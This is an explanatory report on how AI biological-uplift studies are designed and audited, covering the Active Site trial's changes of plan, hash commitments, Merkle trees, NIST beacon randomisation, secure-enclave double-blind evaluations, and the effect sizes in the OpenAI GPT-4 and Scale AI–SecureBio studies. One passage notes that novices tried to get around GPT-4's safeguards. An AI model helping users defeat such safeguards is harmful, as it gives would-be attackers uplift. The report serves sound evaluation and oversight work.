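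Recording forecasts in advance stops people from claiming afterwards that the result was obvious, and the METR post calls them a very useful reference point. Forecasts can also establish in advance how much a particular result would change estimates of risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to assume that a future repeat of the study finds a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. Their median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A developer could similarly state before a study which results would lead it to strengthen its safeguards.

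### What the team added afterwards

Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also used the rest of the data. They fitted a Bayesian model, which combines the data with mild starting assumptions and gives a range of plausible values called a credible interval. The model pooled all five tasks, so someone who passed two and failed three still contributed to the estimate.

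The team's statistical model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. The team chose this model after comparing four versions, which gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But the whole analysis was post hoc, meaning that the team decided on it after seeing the results.

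| Analysis | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, everyone randomised | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; P = 0.759 | Planned, primary |
| Cell culture, everyone randomised | 68.8% with AI, 55.3% without; P = 0.059 | Planned, secondary |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% with AI, 62.5% without; P = 0.025 | Planned, supporting |
| Time to success in cell culture | About six days sooner with AI; P = 0.02 | Planned, exploratory |
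| Progress through 22 steps of four tasks | AI group ahead at 21 | Exploratory, and not described as planned |
| Pooled model, core sequence | 1.32 times as likely with AI (0.69 to 2.35) | Post hoc |
| Pooled model, typical task | 1.42 times as likely with AI (0.74 to 2.62) | Post hoc |

The paper clearly labels the pooled model as post hoc. The distinction is less clear in Active Site's shorter public summary, which follows the planned 5% and 7% directly with a best estimate of uplift for the average novice of between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the post hoc model, and the planned model's range starts much lower, at 0.24. The summary also reports the AI group ahead at 16 of 17 steps, while the paper reports 21 of 22. Both counts favor the AI group, but without a registered list of steps, readers can't tell which count the team would have used if the results had been less consistent.

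In the discussion, the team also writes that AI access "did improve cell culture performance". AI may well have helped, but the evidence from this trial is weaker than that wording suggests. The main planned comparison gave P = 0.059, which misses the team's own 5% threshold. The results that do meet it come from regular attenders (P = 0.025) and from two tests of how quickly people succeeded (P = 0.02 and P = 0.012). The team didn't adjust for testing several outcomes, reasoning that each task reflects a separate skill. A simple adjustment for four secondary outcomes would lower the threshold to 1.25%, and only the P = 0.012 result would pass, very narrowly.

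### Four changes of plan

Hong and colleagues disclose at least four changes to their original methods. The last column of the table concerns a paper that had not disclosed them.

| Change | When | Could a reader have spotted it without the registration? |
|---|---|---|
| An easier standard for moving on from pipetting | Day 2 of the trial | No |
| A lower minimum quantity in the cloning task | Before anyone submitted a sample | No |
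| A success threshold for virus production cut to a fifth | After the trial, before unblinding | No |
| Fisher's exact test in place of a z-test | In the analysis plan, before unblinding | Perhaps, because the sample-size calculation still uses a z-test |

The first two changes look harmless. The first was made because too many people were failing the pipetting test they had to pass before doing anything else, and the second because the original cloning requirement was more than the laboratory kits could yield.

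The change to the virus production threshold matters much more because that task is part of the primary outcome, and by the time of the change the team could have known how many people had passed overall. Hong and colleagues explain that they had given participants too little starting material to reach the original threshold, so they set the new one to match what their own staff achieved. That's a sensible reason, but the paper reports results only for the new threshold. One extra line giving the results under the original would have let readers check whether the change made a difference.

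Blinding analysts to who used AI stops them from favouring one group, but they can still make a finding of "no uplift" almost certain by setting the threshold so high that nearly everyone fails. Active Site lowered its threshold. But if the threshold is raised late in a study that a developer runs on its own model, readers should be suspicious even if everyone involved was blinded.

The team switched from a z-test to Fisher's test because the z-test relies on an approximation that works badly when there are few successes. The switch made no practical difference to the primary outcome, where the published counts give P ≈ 0.64 with a z-test and 0.759 with Fisher's test. It did matter for cell culture, where the percentages correspond to 53 successes out of 77 and 42 out of 76. A plain z-test on those counts gives P ≈ 0.04, which would have counted as significant. The stated reason hardly applies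 to cell culture, where 95 people succeeded, but using one test throughout is reasonable, and the team chose it before anyone analysing the data knew which group it would favour.

Registration would expose undisclosed changes like these only if the original version was specific enough to compare with the paper and the registry preserved it. The American Economic Association's RCT Registry (2025) publishes a dated log of changes to each entry, with "before" and "after" columns. In one entry from October 2025, the researchers uploaded a file titled "Pre-analysis plan - clean (no track changes, sorry for that)". The log shows that something changed and when, but readers have to compare the documents themselves to find out what.

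### The code is public, but the data may not be

Active Site has published the code for its planned and post hoc analyses, with instructions for reproducing them. The paper's data statement links only to the preregistration appendix and the statistical analysis plan, not to a dataset. It is unclear from the paper whether the code repository includes participant-level outcomes.

Readers can recompute the P values for the planned tests from the published counts, because each participant either passed or failed. But the pooled model estimates how skilled each participant was, so rerunning it requires knowing which tasks each person passed. A file with that data would have 153 rows, each with a random code, a group and five entries of pass or fail. It would reveal no biology that the paper doesn't already contain.

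If a team can't release such a file, somebody else can run the code. The World Bank hosts the code for a study of AI assistance in healthcare without all of the underlying data, and includes the results its replicators got when they ran it. Readers can compare those results with the paper's, so they don't have to rely on the researchers alone, though they do have to trust the World Bank.

### Objections

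Critics of preregistration point out that a plan can be too vague to constrain anyone. Active Site's original choice of test, "a one-sided two-proportion z-test", is an example, because the wording leaves open whether to apply a common correction for small samples. For cell culture, P is about 0.04 without the correction and about 0.06 with it, so a team could honestly follow that wording and still choose whether the result was significant.

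Templates for analysis plans help a little. The University of Warwick (2026) gives its trial statisticians one based on published guidelines for what a plan should contain. Writing the analysis code in advance helps more, because the team has to decide whether to apply a statistical correction. A team that tests its code on made-up scores and then registers it has very little room to change the analysis later.

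Another objection is that a plan proves little because researchers often depart from it. Active Site's four changes in one careful trial suggest that they do, at least for laboratory studies that nobody has run before. But forbidding those changes would have been worse, because the team would have kept a virus production threshold that it had made unreasonably hard to reach and a statistical test that didn't suit its data. It makes more sense to ask of each change whether the team disclosed it, when it happened, what the analysts knew at the time and whether the original method gives a different answer. The team answers the first three questions fairly well for all four changes. Readers can use the published counts to check whether the original statistical test gives a different answer, but not whether the original virus production threshold does.

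For AI safety, the strongest objection to prespecifying analyses is that the unplanned findings may be the important ones. Jamie Sleigh titled a 2019 article in *Statistical Analysis Plans*, a reading list for medical researchers, *Is prespecification taking the search out of research?* The worry is more serious when researchers are searching for danger. A drug trial's plan mainly protects patients from a useless drug that looks effective, but in an uplift study the worse mistake may be to overlook real help from the AI. Anyone who read only Active Site's primary outcome would miss the AI group's lead at nearly every step.

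Researchers who have published a plan can still look at those steps, but they can't present what they find as the test they set out to run. A developer can reasonably add safeguards because of a post hoc estimate that gives an 86% chance that the effect is in the worrying direction, since waiting for proof may be dangerous. Using a post hoc estimate to declare a model safe would be much less reasonable, because a team that wants reassurance can keep trying analyses until it gets a reassuring result.

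Exploratory findings can also improve the plan for the next trial. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study, but using the same primary outcome and sample size would probably be a waste. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only about 7% of the AI group to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat. By the same formula as before, detecting even a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% power would take about 350 people per group. A team that can't recruit 700 novices could instead register progress through the 22 steps as its primary outcome. This would give it a much better chance of detecting a modest effect, but reaching a later step is weaker evidence of danger than finishing the work.

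## Proving that a secret plan was fixed in advance

A team that has to keep its rubric secret needs a way to prove that it didn't rewrite the rubric after seeing the answers. It can do this easily by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of a secret document without revealing them.

### Making and opening a commitment

A commitment can be built from a hash function, a program that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, one of the most common, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

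The team in the invented study could commit to its plan in five steps:

1. It saves the final plan, tasks and rubrics as a single file.
2. It generates a salt, which is a long random number (256 bits is plenty).
3. It puts the salt in front of the file and hashes the two together.
4. It publishes the 64-character result somewhere that records the date independently, such as a public AsPredicted entry.
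5. After the study, it gives the file and the salt to a reviewer who can handle hazardous material safely. The reviewer recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one.

If the two hashes match, the reviewer has exactly the file the team had on the published date and can report whether the team followed it. The public has to trust the reviewer's report, but no one has to rely on the team's own account of when it wrote the rubric.

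*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties that make this work. A commitment is "hiding" if it leaks nothing about the document, and "binding" if nobody can feasibly open it to two different documents. Binding comes from the hash function itself, as *Trust but Verify* (2021) explains, while hiding depends on the salt.

Suppose the team publishes its whole plan except for one pass mark, a whole number from 0 to 100, and hashes the complete plan without a salt. Anyone can hash the plan with each of the 101 possible pass marks and see which hash matches. This works however long the plan is, because only the pass mark is unknown. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) warns of the same attack on hashes of short DNA sequences. With a secret 256-bit salt, the guesser would also have to guess the salt, which has about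 10⁷⁷ possible values.

Guessing attacks matter for rubrics because many correct answers are a single name or number. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing tests on subjects such as bioterrorism with the answers hashed, so that people could score a model without an answer key. Bricman considers guessing attacks, but public scoring requires letting anyone check a candidate answer, including people who want to misuse it. An uplift study does not need to take this risk because its graders already have the rubric.

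The main practical danger is carelessness. A team that loses its salt can't open its commitment, and re-saving a document in a newer version of Word may change its hash. The team should keep the exact file and the salt together in at least two secure places.

### Opening one task at a time

With a single hash, the reviewer has to see the whole file to check any of it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets the team reveal individual tasks. For four tasks, the team would hash each one with its own salt, then combine the hashes in pairs:

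- hash A and hash B together give hash AB
- hash C and hash D together give hash CD
- hash AB and hash CD together give the root, which the team publishes

To open task C, the team gives the reviewer the task, its salt, hash D and hash AB. The reviewer hashes task C with its salt, combines the result with hash D to get hash CD, and combines that with hash AB. If the final hash matches the published root, task C was in the original set. The reviewer learns nothing about the other three tasks, because their salts are still secret. Even with 200 tasks, the reviewer needs at most eight extra hashes to check each opened task.

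Anthropic already uses a simpler version for a different kind of hazard, the software flaws that its Claude models find. Its public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026, lists a hash for each finding. Anthropic reveals the details once the finding's disclosure window closes, and readers can then check them against the hash. The dates are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. A biology team that copied this system should post its hashes on a site it doesn't control.

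### Letting chance choose the tasks

Suppose a developer has committed to 200 tasks and 20 of them are defective, perhaps because the rubric rewards a wrong answer. A reviewer has time to check 20 tasks. If the developer picks them, it can simply pick good ones. If chance picks them, the first task is sound with probability 180/200, the next with probability 179/199, and so on for 20 tasks. Multiplying these fractions gives about 0.11, so:

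chance of finding at least one defective task = 1 − 0.11 = 89%

Checking 27 tasks would raise this to 95%. Rarer defects are harder to catch. If only five of the 200 tasks were defective, a sample of 20 would find at least one just 41% of the time. A clean sample of 20 rules out 27 or more defective tasks with 95% confidence, but the test could still contain as many as 26.

The developer must not make the random draw in private either, because it could repeat the draw until the sample missed every defect. That would take about nine attempts on average.

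The Randomness Beacon, a public service run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), removes this opportunity. It posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each set of bits, called a pulse, has a number, a time and a digital signature. NIST also includes the hash of the previous pulse, so even NIST can't change an old one unnoticed. The developer would publish its Merkle root on Monday and announce that a named program will use Friday's noon pulse to select the tasks. Nobody can predict that pulse on Monday, and anyone can repeat the selection once it has been posted.

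The goals listed in NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* include preventing auditors from biasing their selections and preventing the people they audit from knowing those selections in advance. Anyone who doesn't want to rely on NIST alone can combine several beacons. However, the beacons' pulses are useless as salts because they are public.

### How Active Site assigned its groups

Public randomness can also show whether a team rigged its groups. *ROBERT* (Heaton, 2019) describes an economist who has the full list of villages before a trial begins and assigns them all at once, which it calls "a wonderful opportunity for shenanigans". The economist can keep redrawing until the groups look favourable. In the invented study, a team that could predict every student's score and drew the groups 20 times could expect its best draw to give the chatbot group a head start of about 7.5 points,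 more than the whole 6-point uplift. Real predictions would be less accurate, so the head start would be smaller, but readers of the paper would see no sign of it.

Active Site also assigned all 153 participants in one batch. Hong and colleagues report that an independent statistician used an R program seeded from NIST Beacon pulses, whose times the team had registered in advance on AsPredicted. The program assigned people separately within the morning and afternoon sessions so that each had enough laboratory space. The statistician then uploaded the assignments to a database that hid them from the study staff.

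An outsider can look up the registered pulses and rerun the public program, but only with the anonymised participant list in the order the program read it. The paper doesn't link directly to such a list. The order matters because someone who could rearrange the list after seeing the pulse could still choose the groups. A team can prevent this by committing to the ordered list before the pulse appears.

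The date on a commitment shows only that the plan existed by then, and the team might already have had its results. If the team also publishes its commitment before the pulse that decides who gets the chatbot, outsiders can tell that it couldn't have known the difference between the groups when it committed.

### Private registries and sealed deposits

Teams that prefer to avoid cryptography can register a plan privately on AsPredicted or under embargo on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a registry run by the Center for Open Science. OSF embargoes last up to four years, after which the entry becomes public. This makes it harder to bury a plan, but it would also release any rubric that is still dangerous by then. Both options put hazardous text on a general-purpose website, where a hacker or a mistaken click could expose it.

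Depositing the plan with a government AI institute or a secure biosecurity organisation is safer, and the institution can read the plan before the study starts. Outsiders then have to trust the institution not to let the team quietly replace the plan later. Publishing a hash of the deposited file takes little effort and removes most of that worry, while the deposit protects the team against losing its salt. Doing both is probably the best choice for most uplift studies.

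### Proving a result as well as a plan

A commitment fixes a team's plan but can't show that the team followed it. More ambitious methods are meant to prove that a reported score came from the committed test.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes "verifiable testing", which proves that a score follows from a declared test set, a committed model and a specified procedure. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for auditing lenders, reports that earlier researchers have proved accuracy and bias statistics this way without revealing the model. For biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says only that providers could use such proofs. These accounts focus on keeping the model secret, but a hazardous biology test would have to stay secret too.

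*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a workflow in which the model's owner sees the audit data before committing to a model, so the owner can tune the model to the test. An evaluator should require the owner to commit to a model before seeing the data.

Secure hardware is much faster, but it requires trust in the company that made the chip. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how an enclave proves what software it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software and signs the results, in a process called attestation. The evaluator and the model's owner compare these hashes with those of the software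 they agreed to use. They upload the test and the model only after confirming that the hashes match, and the enclave releases only the agreed result.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that publishes a signed record linking the hashes of the model, test code and test data to the score. It worked, but running a compressed version of Llama 3.1 cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of text, often short words), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. Much of that gap came from running the model on general-purpose processors. Newer graphics chips have built-in enclaves, and Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of the one they used at less than 5%.

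In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) judged that such techniques needed significant efficiency improvements before they would suit the most advanced models. In August, Google DeepMind announced a test of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model that ran on a single graphics chip. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the test as the first of its kind. The auditing institute AVERI, which couldn't see the model's weights, tested it on several kinds of harm, including biological weapons, using unpublished prompts that Google couldn't see.

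This was an impressive pilot, but AVERI still had to trust Google a lot. The pilot ran on Google's cloud, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's code was proprietary and went uninspected, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

| Method | What outsiders must trust | Use in biological evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon for assigning groups | The beacon and a fixed participant list | Used by Active Site |
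| Private or embargoed registration | The registry's dates and security | Available, but a poor place for hazardous text |
| Hash commitment or Merkle tree | The hash function, and a reviewer for the contents | Proposed by Bricman for test answers; in routine use at Anthropic for software flaws |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker and any uninspected code | Piloted in 2024 and 2026 |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software | Proposed only |

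In the 2024 pilot, a rehearsal described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues used the old GPT-2 model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of confidential material from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The pilot took 28 minutes. Computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

Neither pilot was an uplift study, and secure hardware would prove less about one. An enclave can prove that a model scored 46 on a test, but not that a student wrote her answers without help or that a biologist graded them carefully. It could prove that the analysis code turned a committed file of scores into the published averages. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues can also attach proof of which model produced each reply, so a team could prove that all 50 students used the same version of the chatbot.

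### Ways around a commitment

A dishonest team can file several commitments and reveal whichever one suits it. Suppose the team in the invented study commits separately to two plans, one that keeps the five rule-breakers and one that drops them. After seeing the scores, it reveals the second plan, reports a significant uplift of 9 points, and shows a valid hash from before the study. Reviewers can prevent this by accepting only commitments that the team listed under the study's public registration before a fixed deadline, and by asking the team to account for every one. A register of all studies would make it harder to hide a spare plan under another study's name.

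A team can also keep its plan secret if the result is embarrassing, because publishing a hash doesn't oblige it to reveal the file. To prevent this, the team has to deposit the file and salt at the start with a reviewer who will open them on a set date, whatever the study finds. If the team refuses to do this, readers should treat its analysis as unplanned. Anthropic's ledger sensibly keeps the hash and date of each withdrawn finding on the public list, with a note that Anthropic withdrew it.

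The hardest problem is that a hash can show that a rubric hasn't changed, but not whether the test is any good. Somebody qualified has to read the tasks before the first participant starts, while the team can still fix them and publish a new commitment. If there are too many to read, the reviewer can check a random sample and return the whole set for correction if any task in the sample has a serious defect.

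## Effect sizes and score distributions

The more detail a study team publishes about its numerical results, the more of the analysis an outsider can repeat.

### Averages, distributions and individual scores

The minimum a team can usefully publish is each group's average score and a confidence interval for the difference. In the invented study, the groups averaged 46 and 40 points, an uplift of 6 with a 95% interval from −2 to +14. A 95% interval is about four standard errors wide, so readers can calculate a standard error of 16 ÷ 4 = 4 points. The uplift is therefore 1.5 standard errors above zero, which gives a two-sided P value of about 0.13. With 50 students in each group, a standard error of 4 also implies a standard deviation of 20. Dividing 6 by 20 gives a standardised effect size of 0.3, which readers can compare with results from studies that used a different scale.

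A full distribution shows how many students in each group got each score. Readers can use it to count how many students passed any given mark, or to run a test that compares ranks instead of averages. They still can't tell which of the internet group's scores belong to the five students who used a chatbot at home.

Participant-level scores solve that problem, because each row gives one person's group, total score and any rule-breaking. If the table also has a column for each task, readers can see whether a few strong students did well on everything.

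| What an outsider wants to know | Averages with intervals | Full distributions | Participant-level scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the P value right? | Roughly | Yes | Yes |
| How many people scored above 80? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does a different statistical test agree? | No | For some tests | Yes |
| What happens without the rule-breakers? | No | No | Yes |
| Did the same people do well on every task? | No | No | Yes, with task columns |

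Readers can learn much less from a chart alone. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, it randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of the model that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) shows the pass rates in a plot. A post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence estimates the novices' rates at 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. Given those ranges, GPT-4o might have multiplied the novices' pass rate by anything from about 1.7 to 3.5.

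### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

An effect size is easy to misread even when it is reported with an interval. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. It also reports that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is only roughly a 3.5-fold increase because the 4.16 figure is an odds ratio.

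The data company Scale AI ran the study with SecureBio. The 57 participants worked only on computers, in two cohorts. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical degrees and some programming experience did longer coding and design tasks. Each typically did one task, either with AI or without. The AI group could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. There were eight sets of tasks, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours.

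Statisticians have three common ways to compare two success rates. The names come from medicine, where the "risk" is the share of people who have some outcome, good or bad. With rates of 5% and 17%:

- the risk difference is 17 − 5 = 12 percentage points;
- the risk ratio is 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4;
- the odds ratio compares successes per failure, so it is (17 ÷ 83) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) = 3.9.

Rounding can explain the gap between 3.9 and 4.16. Rates of 4.8% and 17.3%, for example, would give an odds ratio of about 4.15 and a risk ratio of 3.6.

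Converting an odds ratio into a success rate requires knowing the starting rate. If 5% of answers are right without AI, an odds ratio of 4.16 means about 18% are right with it, and the ends of the interval correspond to 12% and 27%. If the starting rate were 50%, the same odds ratio would mean 81%, which is only 1.6 times as many correct answers. Odds ratios are convenient for statisticians because the usual models for right-or-wrong answers produce them, but most readers will take "4.16 times more accurate" to mean 4.16 times as many correct answers. Other researchers can pass on the mistake. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) list the 4.16 as "accuracy uplift" when they compare earlier work in an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*.

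The choice of measure can also change which result looks most worrying. The table below shows all three measures, calculated from some of the averages that Zhang and colleagues published.

| Task set | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 | 6.1 |
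| One of three coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 | 17.5 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 | Not meaningful, because answers earn partial credit |

The coding task has the largest difference, while the Virology Capabilities Test has the largest ratio. If a team publishes both success rates, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight task sets on which AI gave no uplift. The AI group did better on one of its six parts and worse on three. The task is a long design exercise, and the team gave every participant the key published paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues think this left AI with less to add, because participants no longer had to find the right source. That's plausible, and it would mean that much of AI's help to novices is in finding the right source. But only about 15 people did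 this task, so chance could easily have hidden a moderate benefit.

The team also accidentally left a required section out of the human participants' instructions for the last part, and graded them on seven criteria instead of ten. This makes their scores hard to compare with those of the AI models working alone, which the team graded on all ten. It doesn't explain why the two human groups scored alike, since both had the same instructions.

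Zhang and colleagues list other limitations. The available models changed during the study, although only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4 and the team found no significant effect on the results. A few participants found questions from two public tests online, so the team stopped collecting data early for one of the tests. Participants knew whether they had access to AI. The team logged every use of its own AI platform but couldn't rule out that people in the control condition used a chatbot elsewhere.

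The comparison with experts also calls for some caution because the two groups had different time limits. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on most of the multiple-choice tests.

Under the team's allocation, ten people produced nearly 400 answers to the written and multiple-choice questions. One unusually capable person could strongly influence results like these. To check for this, an outsider would need more than a total for each participant. They would need one row per answer, with codes for the person and the question, and whether the person had AI. SecureBio reports only summary statistics when it tests developers' models, but in this paper it also plots each final score as a dot, so readers can at least see how the scores are spread.

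### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) withheld almost all of its tasks and rubrics but offered the scores for download. The study tested GPT-4, which is long obsolete, but the argument over how to analyse the scores applies to any uplift study.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone did five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than the experts without it. Among the students, the differences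 were 0.25 and 0.41 points.

The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, whereas the students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. Because the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the safeguards, these numbers don't establish that AI helps experts more than students.

OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift" and said that none of the differences was statistically significant. In a footnote, it said that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure, because it would not have needed to adjust for multiple comparisons.

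The adjustment was a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. (The previous discussion of Active Site's four secondary outcomes used the same method.) It guards against false alarms. If an AI system makes no difference and a team runs 50 independent tests, the chance that at least one will look significant is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

OpenAI used five measures, five tasks and two cohorts, which makes 50 comparisons. If it corrected for all of them, a result needed a P value below 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001 to be statistically significant.

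Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have made this correction. He accepts it when researchers try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and report whichever one works. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and Marcus thinks a single test of it needed no correction. He calls the result the opposite of p-hacking, because the unnecessary correction made a real effect look like nothing, though he assumes this was inadvertent. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also identifies the correction as the main objection to the study, and adds that the same difference in scores could have been significant with many more participants.

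Marcus is right about the main question. A Bonferroni correction helps a team decide which of 50 individual comparisons to believe, but it is a poor way to find out whether GPT-4 helped overall. It is also too strict when tests overlap, as they do here, because the accuracy and completeness scores come from the same answers. However, OpenAI doesn't say it named total accuracy as its primary outcome before the study, and a critic who picks that measure now already knows it gives a significant result. Marcus's proposed follow-up, with a larger group of experts and one preregistered test, is better.

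His other statistical argument is weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it reached a high score, which he compares to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task. If the GPT-4 group happened to include more capable people, it would tend to lead on all five, so the five results aren't independent.

OpenAI itself raised the best argument against relying on a strict threshold. It said that most statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, but that a false negative may be far worse when a company is looking for danger. If the true effect on one comparison is 2.5 standard errors, an uncorrected one-sided test would detect it about 80% of the time at the 5% level, but only 28% of the time with a threshold of 0.001. A company that sincerely wants early warning should prefer the 5% threshold and accept some false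 alarms.

Readers can also use the footnote to work out how wide the confidence interval could be, if it refers to the experts and the one-sided t-test that OpenAI describes in its appendix. With 25 people in each group, a significant result means that the 0.88-point gain was at least 1.68 standard errors, so the standard error was at most 0.52. The 95% interval was then no wider than about −0.2 to +1.9. A gain of nearly two points out of ten would be hard to describe as mild. Publishing the interval beside the 0.88 would have made this calculation unnecessary.

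Anyone could have settled more of the dispute by reanalyzing the released scores. Marcus quotes a colleague who thought a more sophisticated analysis "would almost certainly" have shown a strong effect, but he doesn't report running one. Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis since.

### Setting the size of effect in advance

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon tried to avoid this kind of argument by deciding beforehand what would count as "material" uplift. In their study, 527 people with limited expertise wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and specialists scored the plans. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and amounted to at least 10% of the scoring scale, both when people used AI to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to improve an existing one. By this rule, AI gave no material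 uplift in biology.

Requiring a minimum effect size is sensible, because a very large study can find a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter. But the minimum is hard to choose. OpenAI's accuracy scale ran from 1 to 10, so a minimum of 10% of the range would be 0.9 points, and the experts' increase of 0.88 points would fall just short of it.

A fixed minimum works especially badly when success is rare. For one of Amazon's measures, specialists estimated the chance that a plan would lead to a successful release, from 0 to 100%, so a material uplift required a gain of 10 percentage points. For biology, the lowest average for AI-assisted plans was 7%. On that set of ratings, AI couldn't have met the rule even if the comparison plans had scored zero. AI could still have met it on other measures, such as the accuracy of the technical steps. But a team that studies rare successes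 should set its minimum as a ratio, or at least check beforehand that the minimum can be reached.

### When the average hides the danger

A biological attack needs only one person or group to succeed, so the people with the highest scores may matter much more than the average. The same average uplift can have very different effects on them. Suppose that in the invented study a score of 80 is good enough to cause concern, and that one of the 50 students in the internet group gets there. Here are three ways in which the chatbot group could average 46 instead of 40:

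| What the chatbot does | Average | Students at 80 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every student 6 extra points | 46 | About 2 |
| Gives 12 extra points to the weaker half and none to the rest | 46 | 1 |
| Lifts ten students from about 55 to 85 and leaves the rest alone | 46 | 11 |

The figure of 2 in the first row assumes that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. With an average of 40, about 2.3% of scores are above 80. With an average of 46, about 4.5% are. A 15% rise in the average therefore nearly doubles the number of worrying scores, even if everybody benefits equally. In the last row the number is 11 times higher, which readers could not tell from the average.

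Scoring rules can make this problem worse. In OpenAI's study, as Walsh points out, participants who missed an early step got no credit for the steps that followed. Someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing. An AI system that corrected that mistake would greatly raise the person's score, without visibly changing the score of someone stuck on every step.

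OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task. The number was higher with GPT-4 on almost all tasks, though not significantly so. The results were similar with a threshold of 7, and at 9 and 10 only one task had enough people to analyse. Reporting several thresholds is good practice, because a team that reports only one may have picked it after seeing the scores. If the team publishes the full distribution, readers can choose their own thresholds.

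On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it. Marcus described this as making experts four times more likely to succeed and was shocked that neither OpenAI nor the press had mentioned it. The risk ratio is indeed 4, but the evidence behind it is very thin. If GPT-4 made no difference, five successes would still split at least this unevenly in its favour about 17% of the time:

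[C(25,4) × C(25,1) + C(25,5)] ÷ C(50,5) = 369,380 ÷ 2,118,760 = 0.17

This is a one-sided Fisher's exact test, the same test Active Site used. C(25,4) is the number of ways to choose four people from 25. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio is 0.5 to 33. If one more person in the internet group had reached the threshold, the ratio would have been 2. Marcus also chose this task from five after seeing the results, which further weakens the evidence.

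The effect may still be real. A true difference between rates of 4% and 16% would be very serious, and a study with 25 people per group is likely to miss it. By the formula used earlier for Active Site's trial, a team would need about 103 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting it, and few teams can recruit that many experts. But if several small studies publish their score distributions, other researchers can combine the top scores, which they can't do with averages.

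Counting the top scores is useful only with a comparison group. Gupta and colleagues report that specialists rated 19% of the AI-assisted biology work as equivalent to expert instruction or better. The specialists did not rate the internet-only work on the same scale, so readers can't tell how much of the 19% was due to AI.

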